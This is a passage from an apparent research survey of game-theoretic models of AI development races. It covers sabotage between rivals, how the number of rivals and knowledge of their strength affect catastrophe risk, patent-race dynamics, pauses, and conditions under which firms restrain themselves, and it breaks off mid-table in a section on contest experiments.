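If sabotage has no effect on the risk, the loss cancels out, as it did in Tan's model. Otherwise, a larger loss encourages sabotage that lowers the risk and discourages sabotage that raises it. With D = 300, rivals would not sabotage if each unit of sabotage raised the risk by more than about 0.29 percentage points. If each unit lowered the risk by more than about 0.33 points, sabotage would be worthwhile even for a rival with no hope of winning.

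Whether the effect of sabotage is positive or negative depends on what the victim does with the delay. An example again uses Tan's formula for safety research, with two years of work reducing the risk from 100% to 20%.

- A six-month delay that the victim spends on safety research lowers the risk to 13%.
- A delay that also stops the victim's safety research leaves it at 20%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, though they oppose racing, set out an argument that could have this result. Alignment researchers may need more capable systems to study, so slowing AI would slow their work too.
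- If the victim then skips nine months of safety research to catch up, the risk rises to 24%.

Delay lowers the risk only if it adds more months of safety research than the victim gives up by rushing. Sabotage that slows the victim's safety team more than the rest of the company could also raise the risk, even if nobody rushed.

The effect of sabotage also depends on who the victim is. In the example from Bova and colleagues' model, before any pledge, a leader ahead by 0.2 could win with 40% safety. Sabotage that cuts the lead to 0.1 reduces safety to 20%, while sabotage of the follower that widens the lead to 0.3 raises it to 60%. Since rivals tend to target the strongest contestant, sabotage in this model would more often make the race more dangerous than safer.

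In Polborn's model, if two players sabotage each other and halve the strength of each other's technology, a player who loosens its restraints by 1% still improves its odds as much as before. The players therefore choose the same restraints as they would without sabotage and face the same risk.

### Open questions about feasibility

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask when countries could keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that favours an international halt to dangerous AI development. They call the scenario Threat of Sabotage and compare it to the "mutual assured AI malfunction" that Hendrycks and colleagues described in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They consider thinking about it to be at an early stage, and leave several questions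 open:

- Can countries see each other's projects well enough? Barnett and Scher think that visibility and the potential for sabotage are probably both high while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.
- Will security be at the right level? It would have to be strong enough to keep AI systems from non-state groups but weak enough for rival states to observe and disrupt the projects.
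- How effective are the main ways of sabotaging a project, and would using them lead to escalation?
- How long would a country take to produce its own chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability? The answers would help show how fast a victim could recover.
- What could turn mutual threats into an agreement that both sides can verify?

All the examples above treat T as a fixed number, but the victim partly chooses it through its security. Chowdhury and Gürtler wrote in 2015 that economists had not yet studied defences against sabotage in contests. A country that could lower T would have a reason to do so, but better security would also weaken the threat that was supposed to keep development slow.

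The risk of escalation raises the cost of sabotage. In the example where sabotage divides and T = 1, suppose each unit adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a war that would cost each rival 3,000. The expected cost of a unit to the rival using it then rises from 1 to 4, and each rival reduces its sabotage from 24 to about 5. But each also bears the risk created by the other's sabotage, so its expected payoff falls from 1 to about −12.

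Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in this scenario, the risk of losing control of AI as medium and the risk of misuse as low. They see the scenario's main advantages as slower AI development and the limited cooperation it requires. The example where sabotage divides also slows development, since little research survives, but the rivals spend resources worth almost the entire prize. A threat that deterred AI development without being carried out would use far fewer resources. A static model cannot represent such a threat, because each rival chooses without seeing what the other has done.

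## Whether more rivals, or more knowledge of them, raise the danger

Most of the examples so far have had two or three rivals who knew each other's strength. Armstrong and colleagues, who circulated their model in 2013 and published it in 2016, varied both conditions. They found that an AI disaster usually becomes more likely as rivals are added, and also as rivals learn more about their own and each other's abilities. Later models give different answers on both points, mostly because of a few assumptions about who creates the risk and where the resources come from.

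### Skill, safety and enmity

This is the model that Bova and colleagues adapted for their windfall pledge. Each of n teams has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, so capability matters more when μ is large. The team with the highest c − s, where s is its level of safety, builds AI first, and that AI works safely with probability s. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, which runs from 0, if the teams do not mind who wins, to 1, if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

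Suppose that no team knows any capability, including its own. If all choose the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es to it. But if it wins, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n on average. Gain and cost balance when

es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

and the teams choose full safety if μ is at least en. A team's shortcuts hurt it only if it wins, and it wins less often when there are more teams, so extra teams make shortcuts cheaper.

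Teams that know more behave differently:

- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety of c/(e(n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take the most risk.
- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses a safety of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, as in the pledge example.

With e = 0.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

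| Importance of skill μ | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 6 | 2 | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| 6 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 19% |

When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, extra teams add danger because they shrink the leader's average lead, from μ/3 with two teams to μ/6 with five.

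The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ = 6, five teams are safer than two. A team takes risks only if its capability is below 1.5 when there are two teams, or below 3 when there are five. The most capable team wins, so the winner takes risks only if every team is below the threshold. This happens 6.3% of the time with two teams and 3.1% with five. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless thought that encouraging teams to merge was the most useful policy on the number of teams, since dividing them would help only in very specific situations.

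### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a new team arrives with its own capability and takes nothing from the others. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide scarce resources between safety and speed, and speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first. Fragmentation, meaning more firms in the industry, shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

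A simpler example than their model shows why the fixed pool matters. Suppose each firm's chance of reaching AGI first is its share of total spending on speed. The winner's AGI is safe with probability y/40, where y is what the winner spent on safety. Losers get nothing, and so does the winner if its AGI is unsafe. With n equal firms, each spends a fraction (n − 1)/(2n − 1) of its budget on speed and the rest on safety.

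| Firms | Share of budget spent on speed | Risk if the firms split a pool of 100 | Risk if each firm has 50 of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 40% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 | 44% | 72% | 31% |

Adding firms raises the risk in both cases, because each firm has more rivals to beat. But the increase is much larger when the firms split a pool of resources, since the winner is a smaller firm with less to spend on safety. Sharing safety research would reduce this effect.

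For AI, whether to assume a fixed supply of resources may depend on the time span. The supply of advanced chips and experienced researchers is limited in any one year, so a new laboratory takes some of them from the others. Over several years, a new laboratory can bring in new investors, and chip makers can build more factories.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Co-author Wioletta Dziuda gives much the same reason as Tan, that a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it takes part (UChicago Harris, 2026).

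With V = 100 and D = 300, achieving AGI has a negative expected value once the risk exceeds V/(V + D), or 25%. Firms that behaved as in the table would pass that point when a third firm joined a shared pool. Firms that feared a loss of 300 would spend more on safety than those in the table, so the critical size would be larger.

Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make AGI safer when there are few firms, because the firms can then invest in both safety and speed. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A general limit on chips could make a concentrated industry less safe.

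### When a third player makes the others more careful

Polborn, who helped build that model, reached the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals in his own earlier paper. There, the player with the loosest restraints determines the risk for everyone. A single player has no reason to take risks for an uncontested prize, so the danger appears when a second player joins and falls as more do.

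When one of n evenly matched players loosens its restraints by 1%, its chance of winning rises by about r(n − 1)/n² percentage points. That is 0.25r with two players, 0.22r with three and 0.09r with ten, because it is harder to beat many rivals than one. If V is much smaller than D, the loss from a catastrophe hardly changes with the number of players, because each player loses D however many others there are, and its lost expected winnings add little. So as players join, the incentive to loosen restraints shrinks while the deterrent stays almost the same.

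When V is a tenth of D and the decisiveness r is 30, Polborn's formula gives a catastrophe probability of 41.7% for two players, 39.2% for three and 21.1% for ten. But the formula tests only whether a player would gain by loosening its restraints slightly, and with many players, loosening them further can be worthwhile.

Let V = 100 and D = 1,000, and suppose that ten players have settled at a risk of 21.1%. Each expects to lose 203. If one loosens its restraints by 10%, the risk rises to 23.2%, but its chance of winning rises from 10% to 66%, and it expects to lose only 181. The players therefore cannot settle at 21.1%. The lowest risk at which no step of any size is worthwhile is:

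| Players | Polborn's formula | Lowest risk once larger steps are checked |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 39.2% | 40.5% |
| 10 | 21.1% | 34.4% |

Two players are still the worst case, but adding eight more helps only about a third as much as the formula suggests.

Polborn's result also requires that winning be worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe. On Bostrom's figures, used earlier, winning is worth 34 times that loss. If r = 3 and only the winner receives this gain, the risk is 59% with two players, rises to 68% with seven and then declines. With a prize this large, each player would mainly lose its expected winnings in a catastrophe, and these shrink as more players share the chance of winning.

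These figures also describe the best equilibrium, in which every player trusts the others to hold back. One reckless player is enough to ruin it. If each rival independently has a 5% chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 5% for a player with one rival and 37% for a player with nine. Polborn's model has no reckless players, so it leaves out one way in which more rivals could raise the danger.

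### When every rival adds its own danger

Polborn's extra players are harmless partly because they bring no new danger. They all face the same unknown critical level, so ten equally loose players are no more likely to reach it than one. Suppose instead that each player's technology has its own independent critical level, as in an earlier example with two players. With r = 1 and V at a tenth of D, the best equilibrium carries these risks:

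| Players | Risk if all share one critical level | Risk each player creates if the levels are independent | Total risk if the levels are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 8.5% |

Each player becomes more careful as others join, just as Polborn found, but the total danger rises because there are more sources of it. His conclusion about the number of rivals therefore depends on whether AI developers would fail separately or together, for example because they all train their systems with the same flawed method. Their failures would probably be partly linked, but nobody knows how closely.

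Gan finds that more laboratories make the race more dangerous. When he changes their number and keeps his other main assumptions, the laboratories behave as follows:

| Laboratories | Danger a month's delay must remove to be worthwhile | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

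A fifth laboratory changes nothing, because four have already reached the ceiling on research spending.

Each of these laboratories keeps its own computing power when another joins, rather than splitting a fixed pool. Gan assumes that the total danger at a given research share is the same however many laboratories there are, so with four laboratories, each contributes a quarter of it. The extra risk from another laboratory therefore comes entirely from faster research.

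The laboratories speed up mainly because each counts a smaller part of the danger as rivals join. With two laboratories, each counts half of the danger that its research would add if everyone did the same, and with four it counts a quarter. If each counted its whole contribution, a month's delay would have to remove 2.5% with two laboratories, 2.75% with three and 2.7% with four. The contest itself therefore gives them little more reason to speed up as their number grows, which is closer to Polborn's result. In his model, the loosest player bears the full effect of any further loosening, however many rivals there are.

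Gan also tries assuming that each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger of its own. The amount a month's delay must remove is then highest with three laboratories, at 8.3%, and falls to 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five, so laboratories can become more careful as their number grows. Total risk still rises with the number of laboratories in every case he calculates, from one to five, as it does with independent critical levels.

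The number of rivals also affects whether restraint spreads. Dziuda and her co-authors expect that if one firm credibly commits to a slower, safer race, its competitors will slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down only if the prize V exceeds n(n − 2) times B, where n is the number of laboratories and B is the amount each surviving laboratory is worth anyway. With two laboratories, any prize is large enough. The threshold is three times B with three laboratories, as mentioned earlier, eight times with four and fifteen times with five.

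A merger that leaves fewer laboratories would reduce the risk in Gan's model and in that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In Gan's model, it would also make a promise by one laboratory more effective. In Polborn's model, merging three players into two would slightly increase the risk, and only a merger into one would remove it. That merger would also give one company or government sole control of the technology, a drawback that none of these calculations includes.

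### Knowing how strong the rivals are

Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that, in their model, teams are always safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this state, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Developers now have many tests that show where they stand, but they still do not know how far they are from AGI.

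Once each team knows its own capability, whether learning the others' capabilities raises the risk depends on μ and e. A weak team that knows only its own capability takes risks because it fears that the others are stronger. A team that knows all the capabilities takes risks when a rival is close behind. As μ rises and skill matters more, it becomes very unlikely that all the teams are weak, but only somewhat less likely that the best two are close. In the table for e = 0.5, raising μ from 2 to 6 with two teams cuts the risk from 19% to 2.1% if each knows only its own capability, and from 23% to 8.1% if each knows both. Shared knowledge is safer below μ = 1.67 and more dangerous above it. With e = 1, shared knowledge is never safer.

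Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that in this model the team with the highest c − s always wins, however small its lead. They replace that rule with the difference form. With a decisiveness of k = 6, a lead of 0.1 in c − s gives a state a 65% chance of beating its only rival. An infinite k reproduces the original model.

The effect of information can be worked out for two states with μ = 1 and e = 1. If they know they are level, each chooses a safety of 2/k, or full safety if k is 2 or less. The risk of disaster in three situations is:

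| Decisiveness k | Neither knows any capability | Both know they are level | Both know that one is 0.5 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12% | 33% | 25% |
| 6 | 35% | 67% | 52% |
| Infinite | 50% | 100% | 50% |

When the states learn that they are level, they cut corners, because a small sacrifice of safety might decide the race. Learning that one of them is well ahead is less dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe these as opposing effects, and which one dominates depends mainly on decisiveness (k). In one set of calculations, shared knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when k is above about 6, and safer when k is below that.

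As decisiveness falls, states that know each other's capabilities quickly become more careful, since giving up safety no longer gives them a large advantage even in a close race. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly. Luck also lets weak states win more often, and weak states take the most risk when capabilities are private. Emery-Xu and colleagues do agree with the original paper that knowing nobody's capability is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own.

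They also consider the case where the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's. Take two states that know neither their own capability nor the other's, with μ = 1, e = 1 and an infinite k. If only the winner's safety counts, each chooses a safety of 50%. If both states' safety levels count equally, each chooses 25%, and the risk rises from 50% to 75%. Each state now gets only half the benefit of its own caution, but that caution still lowers its chance of winning by as much as before. The same dilution of the benefit produces Gan's result about the number of laboratories.

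### What past races suggest about secrecy

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their argument with several historical cases. In the late 1950s, the American air force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961, when it discovered its mistake, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have slowed that race.

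The launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 had the opposite effect. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress and given its own satellite programme a low priority. The launch showed that the Soviets were ahead, but the race was close, and the United States launched a satellite about four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without prompting its rivals to start programmes of their own.

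These cases are suggestive, but they do not test the model, because they show governments speeding up or holding back and give little evidence of how much safety anyone gave up. The missile case also shows that public statements may not reveal a rival's true capabilities. Khrushchev's claims were a bluff, and a rival that wants to look strong will always have a reason to make such claims. Revealing capabilities would therefore require some way of checking them.

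If companies racing to AGI learned each other's true capabilities, they might find that they were nearly level, since the lead on public tests has usually lasted only weeks. In this model, that is the most dangerous thing they could learn. Whether it would be more dangerous than the present mixture of public tests and private systems depends on how decisive the race is, and the attempts described earlier to fit decisiveness to a scenario could not establish how decisive it is.

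### Knowing what the rivals are doing

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu and their colleagues, each team chooses its safety once, so it can use information only to judge how close the race is. Over a longer race, a team can also use information to check whether a rival is keeping to an agreed pace. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms' new capabilities stay hidden until deployment. A firm that secretly exceeds the agreed pace can then build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive.

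*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop developing for good. If each firm immediately sees when another stops, there is a limit to how far any firm will push the technology, and the argument extends to more than two firms. If news of a rival's decision travels slowly enough, racing forever can become an equilibrium. But faster news is not always better, because it can also tempt each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop.

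These results concern knowledge of what rivals do, while the danger that Armstrong and colleagues identified comes from knowing how strong rivals are. An agreement might be able to provide the first kind of knowledge without the second. For example, inspectors could report whether each laboratory was keeping to a training limit without publishing how well its latest system performed.

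## One simultaneous choice or a race over time

Inspectors can check a training limit only if developers keep making choices after the race has begun. In most of the contests discussed so far, all rivals chose once, at the same time. A single simultaneous choice can still fairly represent a race that lasts for years, and work on patent races shows when it does.

### When a race reduces to a single contest

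In a patent race, firms decide how much to invest in research, and the first to make a discovery gets the patent. IPdigit's *Patent races pros and cons* (2014) traces the literature to Loury (1979) and to Lee and Wilde (1980). Discovery in these models is memoryless, meaning a firm's chance of success in the next month does not depend on its past research.

Suppose rival 1 has a constant chance of success, at a rate of h₁ a year, and rival 2 has a rate of h₂. The probability that neither has succeeded by time t is e^(−(h₁+h₂)t). Multiplying this by h₁ gives the rate at which rival 1 wins at time t, and adding this up over all future times gives

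p₁ = h₁ / (h₁ + h₂)

If each rival's rate is proportional to its effort, this is the ratio form with r = 1. If the rate rises with the square root of effort, r is 0.5. *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games* (Baye and Hoppe, 2003) identifies conditions under which a patent race gives rivals the same incentives as a Tullock contest.

A shared catastrophe fits into the same formula. If it strikes at a constant rate of m a year until somebody wins, rival 1's chance becomes

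p₁ = h₁ / (m + h₁ + h₂)

With rates of 0.3 and 0.2 for the rivals and 0.05 for the catastrophe, rival 1 wins 54.5% of the time, rival 2 wins 36.4% of the time, and the catastrophe comes first 9.1% of the time.

If the rivals discount the future at a rate of δ a year, δ is added to the catastrophe rate m in the denominator, and a prize of V is worth Vh₁/(δ + m + h₁ + h₂) to rival 1 today. With V = 100 and δ = 0.05, that is 50, compared with 54.5 without discounting. A 5% discount rate therefore lowers the value of the prize exactly as much as a 5% annual rate of catastrophe, but a catastrophe also imposes a loss of D on each rival.

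If m is constant, going faster makes a catastrophe less likely. When both rivals double their rates, the chance that a catastrophe comes before either rival wins falls from 9.1% to 4.8%, because they spend less time exposed to it. If m is always a tenth of h₁ + h₂, the chance is 9.1% at any speed, as in the earlier contest with a fixed risk. Going faster raises the chance of a catastrophe only if m rises proportionally more than h₁ + h₂.

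The equivalence also depends on when the rivals pay. Suppose the prize is 100, the discount rate is 10%, there is no catastrophe, and a discovery rate of h costs 100h². If rivals pay once at the start, two rivals each choose a rate of about 0.35 a year, and three each choose about 0.32. If they pay 100h² every year until one of them wins, two rivals each choose 0.36 and three each choose 0.41, because an extra rival ends the race sooner, so each pays for less time. Therefore, the static prediction that each rival spends less when others join fits a developer that buys its chips in advance better than one that rents them by the month.

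### Visible leads

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) point out in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a memoryless contest is not really a race, because no firm can pull ahead. They find that when progress accumulates and rivals can see it, a follower may give up even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, unless it can jump ahead. Harris and Vickers (1987) also studied how firms that fall behind become discouraged, in *Racing with Uncertainty*.

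For example, suppose AGI takes two breakthroughs, and the first rival to make both gets a prize of 100. The rivals compete for one breakthrough at a time, in a contest with r = 1, and see who wins it. The last contest is the easiest to solve. If each rival has one breakthrough, each spends 25 and has an expected payoff of 25. Working backwards from there gives:

| Position | Effort of the leader | Effort of the follower | Total effort |
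|---|---|---|---|
| No breakthroughs yet | 16.4 | 16.4 | 32.8 |
| One rival has a breakthrough | 14.1 | 4.7 | 18.8 |
| Each rival has one | 25 | 25 | 50 |

The follower spends little because another breakthrough would only bring it level, and it would then face another costly contest. The rival that makes the first breakthrough wins the race 87.5% of the time, although the two started as equals. On average, the rivals spend 64 in total, compared with 50 in a single contest. A static model has only one level of effort, so it misses both the drop in spending when one rival pulls ahead and the surge when the other catches up.

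Followers are less discouraged when they can leapfrog the leader. If a follower's breakthrough puts it ahead instead of level, so that it needs only one more to win, the follower spends 10.5 and the leader 21.1. Distillation and open weights help AI developers catch up quickly, so followers have less reason to give up than in the table. If leads began to compound, the table would fit better, and a discouraged follower would put less pressure on the leader to cut corners on safety.

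Real laggards do not always behave as these models predict. Doraszelski (2003) gives the example of the race to sequence the human genome. The Human Genome Project sped up greatly in 1999, but Celera Genomics, which started as the underdog, finished a draft first in 2000. According to Doraszelski, neither memoryless races nor races in stages could explain this.

A laggard can also try to slow the leader. Bar (2006), in *Defensive publications in an R&D race*, found that firms publish findings when they are behind and a rival is close to winning. Publication makes the final discovery harder to patent, which sets both firms back and gives the laggard time to catch up. In Bar's model a single firm publishes for its own advantage and prolongs the race, whereas in Gan's model immediate publication by every laboratory removes the incentive to hurry. An AI developer that is behind might release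 its model's weights to reduce what the leader can charge, but that would not necessarily delay the leader's next model.

### When the contest continues after the first win

A static model ends when somebody wins. An article in Lawfare argues that an AI arms race has no finish line short of a pre-emptive conquest of a peaceful competitor. If so, the value of winning once depends on how long the lead lasts.

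Suppose the leader earns 10 a year and the follower nothing, and the lead changes hands at a rate of s a year. With a discount rate of δ, leading is worth more than following by

10 / (δ + 2s)

The term 2s appears because a change of places costs the leader its income and gives that income to the follower. With δ = 0.05, the values are:

| Average length of a lead | Gap between leading and following | Effort of each rival to lead first, with r = 1 |
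|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 200 | 50 |
| Ten years | 40 | 10 |
| One year | 4.9 | 1.2 |

The technology produces the same income in every row. Using its whole value of 200 as V would therefore overestimate the initial effort about fortyfold if leads lasted a year. But rivals would also spend later to win back the lead, so a small prize for the first win doesn't necessarily mean low spending over the whole period.

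If some rivals believe that the next win will be permanent, they will spend far more on it than on earlier ones. A series of short, fairly cheap contests could therefore end with a very expensive one.

### What a pause can achieve

In a static contest, holding back only reduces a rival's effort, but in a race it can also give safety research time to catch up. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models such a race, where waiting allows further learning. Tan's game, which compares payoffs at the moment of deployment, gives waiting much less weight.

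In Gan's model, a laboratory that stops capability research continues its safety research. A year of safety research at the usual rate multiplies the danger at every later capability level by 0.36. The laboratory's existing systems remain dangerous during the pause, though less so as safety knowledge grows.

The value of a pause therefore depends on when it happens and what else continues meanwhile. Gan's formulas give these risks for a laboratory that would otherwise need 18 months, as in his main scenario:

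| Twelve-month pause | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| At the start, with computing power frozen | 40% |
| At the start, while computing power keeps doubling every six months | 52% |
| Halfway up the capability scale, with computing power frozen | 67% |

Gan used the 40% figure to set how well safety research works, and the results for the other two pauses follow from his assumptions. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, the laboratory resumes with four times as much and finishes in 11 months instead of 18. It then loses more than half of the extra time the pause gave it for safety research. The pause halfway up the scale comes after about 15 months, and the laboratory then spends a year with systems that are already dangerous.

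Gan assumes that safety research is as productive during an early pause as later. If researchers need advanced systems to study, an early pause achieves less than the table suggests, and the case for a later one is stronger.

### Restraint as a reply

*IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper on technology races, points out that static models also cannot show whether the threat of mutual defection would sustain restraint, because these models have a known end.

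In the basic contest with a prize of 100 and r = 1, an agreement to spend only 5 each would raise each rival's expected payoff from 25 to 45, but it fails because a rival that breaks it can get about 60. The agreement can hold if the contest may be repeated and each rival threatens to spend 25 in every later round if the other breaks it. A rival that breaks it then gains about 15 now but loses 20 in each later round, so the agreement holds if the chance of another round is at least 43%, ignoring discounting.

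The threat is weakest near the end of the race. If the rivals thought the next round had a 60% chance of producing a permanent winner, they would go back to spending 25 each.

A rival can also respond when a firm stops for good. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which two firms share a growing prize according to the difference form with decisiveness k. The prize grows by 30% a year with a firm's own technology, and the rate of catastrophe starts at 0.2 a year and rises by 40% a year, both compounded continuously. Each firm sees at once when its rival stops, which rules out an endless race. In every equilibrium, both firms stop by the time the rate of catastrophe reaches 0.3 + k/2. If k is 0, they stop within about a year, with a risk of catastrophe of up to 22% by then. If k is 1, they may continue for about three and a half years, by which time the risk is 78%.

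### A race against a safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that care only about profit and can slow down, pause and speed up again, and ask when they would restrain themselves. The most advanced firm creates no danger while its capability is below a safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research or institutions. Above the threshold, a catastrophe can happen at any time and end both firms' profits.

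Each firm's capability advances at a speed between 0 and 1, and the threshold advances at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. A firm's profit grows at a rate of α for each unit of its own capability and shrinks at a rate of β for each unit of its rival's. "Pacing" means advancing together with the threshold, at speed g, and "racing" means advancing at speed 1. A firm pays nothing extra to advance faster.

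Let the rate of catastrophe above the threshold be a constant λ, and suppose the firms start level on the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, and the present value of a profit that is now 1 a year is

1 / (δ + λ − (α − β))

If both pace, there is no danger but profits grow more slowly, and the value is

1 / (δ − g(α − β))

Here, too, the danger has the same effect as a higher discount rate. Pacing together is better when λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the growth that both firms give up. If a firm expects its rival to race, pacing alone reduces its growth by the larger amount (1 − g)α, because it doesn't benefit from a slower rival. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium until λ exceeds (1 − g)α.

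With α = 0.2, β = 0.15, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 10%, the two limits are 2.5% and 10% a year.

| Rate of catastrophe above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 13.3 | Racing only |
| 5% | 10 | 13.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 12% | 5.9 | 13.3 | Pacing only |

The race is hardest to stop when the annual risk of catastrophe is lowest. At 2% a year, two racing firms have an 18% chance of catastrophe within ten years, and neither can be held to a slower pace. At 5%, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, as in a trust game. At 12%, a leading firm would slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing, so a permanent race is no longer an equilibrium.

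Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle case with different numbers. A leader on the threshold, slightly ahead of its rival, gets a value of 0.345 by racing at once. If it paces until its rival catches up and the rival then races on, it gets 0.340. If the rival paces too, their formulas give 0.370. Pacing therefore lowers the leader's value by about 1.5% if the rival races on and raises it by about 7% if the rival also paces, so the leader does better by pacing if the chance that the rival will do the same is above about 17%.

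The follower in this equilibrium races until it catches up with the leader. It has no reason to be discouraged, since going faster takes no extra resources and only the leader's capability creates danger. If catching up took a lot of resources, the follower might behave more like the one in the two-breakthrough race.

Firms that are already far above the threshold may race even when pacing is an equilibrium, because they would have to pause until safety caught up, earning less while still in danger. With the numbers in the table, two firms that are level with each other would accept a wait of up to 4.6 years if the danger is 5% a year and up to 8.6 years if it is 12%. They would race if the wait were any longer. Firms that delay too long may therefore be unable to agree to slow down.

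Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the limits fall to 1% and 4%, and a danger of 5% now rules out a permanent race. When the danger increases with the distance above the threshold, more patient firms are more willing to pace, because they give more weight to later, more dangerous years.

These results hold for simple strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also consider threats that depend on past behaviour, such as racing forever after any breach. When the danger is low enough for racing to remain a believable threat, they find that threats can sustain permanent pacing if and only if it is worth more to both firms than racing. If racing is worth more and firms discount the future heavily enough, racing forever is the only equilibrium outcome when they start level on the threshold.

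The model probably understates the case for restraint in one respect, because its firms lose only their profits in a catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find it easier to pace. The model may also overstate the prospects for restraint, because its threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. A race could take researchers and computing power away from safety, which would lower g and make racing harder to stop.

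### Secret advances

Hiding progress can matter a great deal when progress accumulates, but it makes no difference in a memoryless race, where past work does not change anyone's prospects. Hopenhayn and Squintani study patent races in which a firm with a breakthrough may gain by delaying its disclosure. In the two-breakthrough race, a first success would not discourage the other side if it were hidden.

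Fudenberg and Koh's earlier finding, that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, assumes a fixed delay before a firm deploys a new system and its rival can see it. The same numbers as in the table give the longest delay at which pacing can last:

| Rate of catastrophe above the threshold | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 2% | Pacing cannot last at any delay |
| 3% | 11 months |
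| 4% | 2.7 years |
| 5% | 4.7 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

Secrecy therefore matters most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside a firm, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on systems before their release. But they assume that a hidden system creates no profit or danger until it is deployed. If a system could escape or cause harm inside a laboratory, secret racing would be more dangerous than it is in their model.

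Firms may also doubt that a rival would ever stop, even if they could see what it was doing. *Racing to Ruin* includes a case in which each firm might be of a kind that never stops. Its numbers describe a very dangerous technology, with a rate of catastrophe of 1 a year. If news of a rival's stop takes two years on average to arrive, the authors' formulas give three outcomes:

- If each firm thinks there is less than a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop, both race until a catastrophe happens.
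- If the chance is between 9% and 17%, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria.
- If the chance is above 17%, an endless race between two willing firms becomes steadily less likely. At 50%, its probability is at most 4%.

If the average delay falls to 15 months, the two limits become 11% and 13%. Two firms that put the chance at 10% could have stopped together when news was slower, but now each would rather wait to see the other stop first, so both keep racing. For two willing firms that put the chance at 15%, an endless race could have been certain when news was slower, but its probability is now at most 67%.

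## How contest predictions compare with observed behaviour

In the models so far, rivals work out their best replies and act on them. Economists have tested this assumption in experiments, where they can set the prize and the rule for winning. Nobody can run such an experiment on AI developers, but several of them publicly slowed down in 2026, which gives some evidence about the game they think they are playing.

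### Experiments with known rules

In a typical experiment, each participant receives some money and decides how much to spend on a chance of winning a prize. The chance follows the ratio form with r = 1, so spending works like buying lottery tickets. In the first such experiment, by Millner and Pratt in 1989, pairs competed for $8. In equilibrium each participant would spend $2, but the average was $2.24.

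That 12% excess is small compared with those in other experiments. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 experiments and found that participants spent significantly more than the equilibrium in 28 of them. The median excess was 72%. At that level, two rivals competing for a prize of 100 would each spend 43 instead of 25, and each rival's expected payoff would fall from 25 to 7.

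The excess tends to grow with the number of participants. Sheremeta's table includes an experiment by Lim and co-authors with a prize of 1,000, from which the totals and payoffs follow:

| Participants | Equilibrium effort of each | Actual effort of each | Actual total | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 325 | 650 | 175 |
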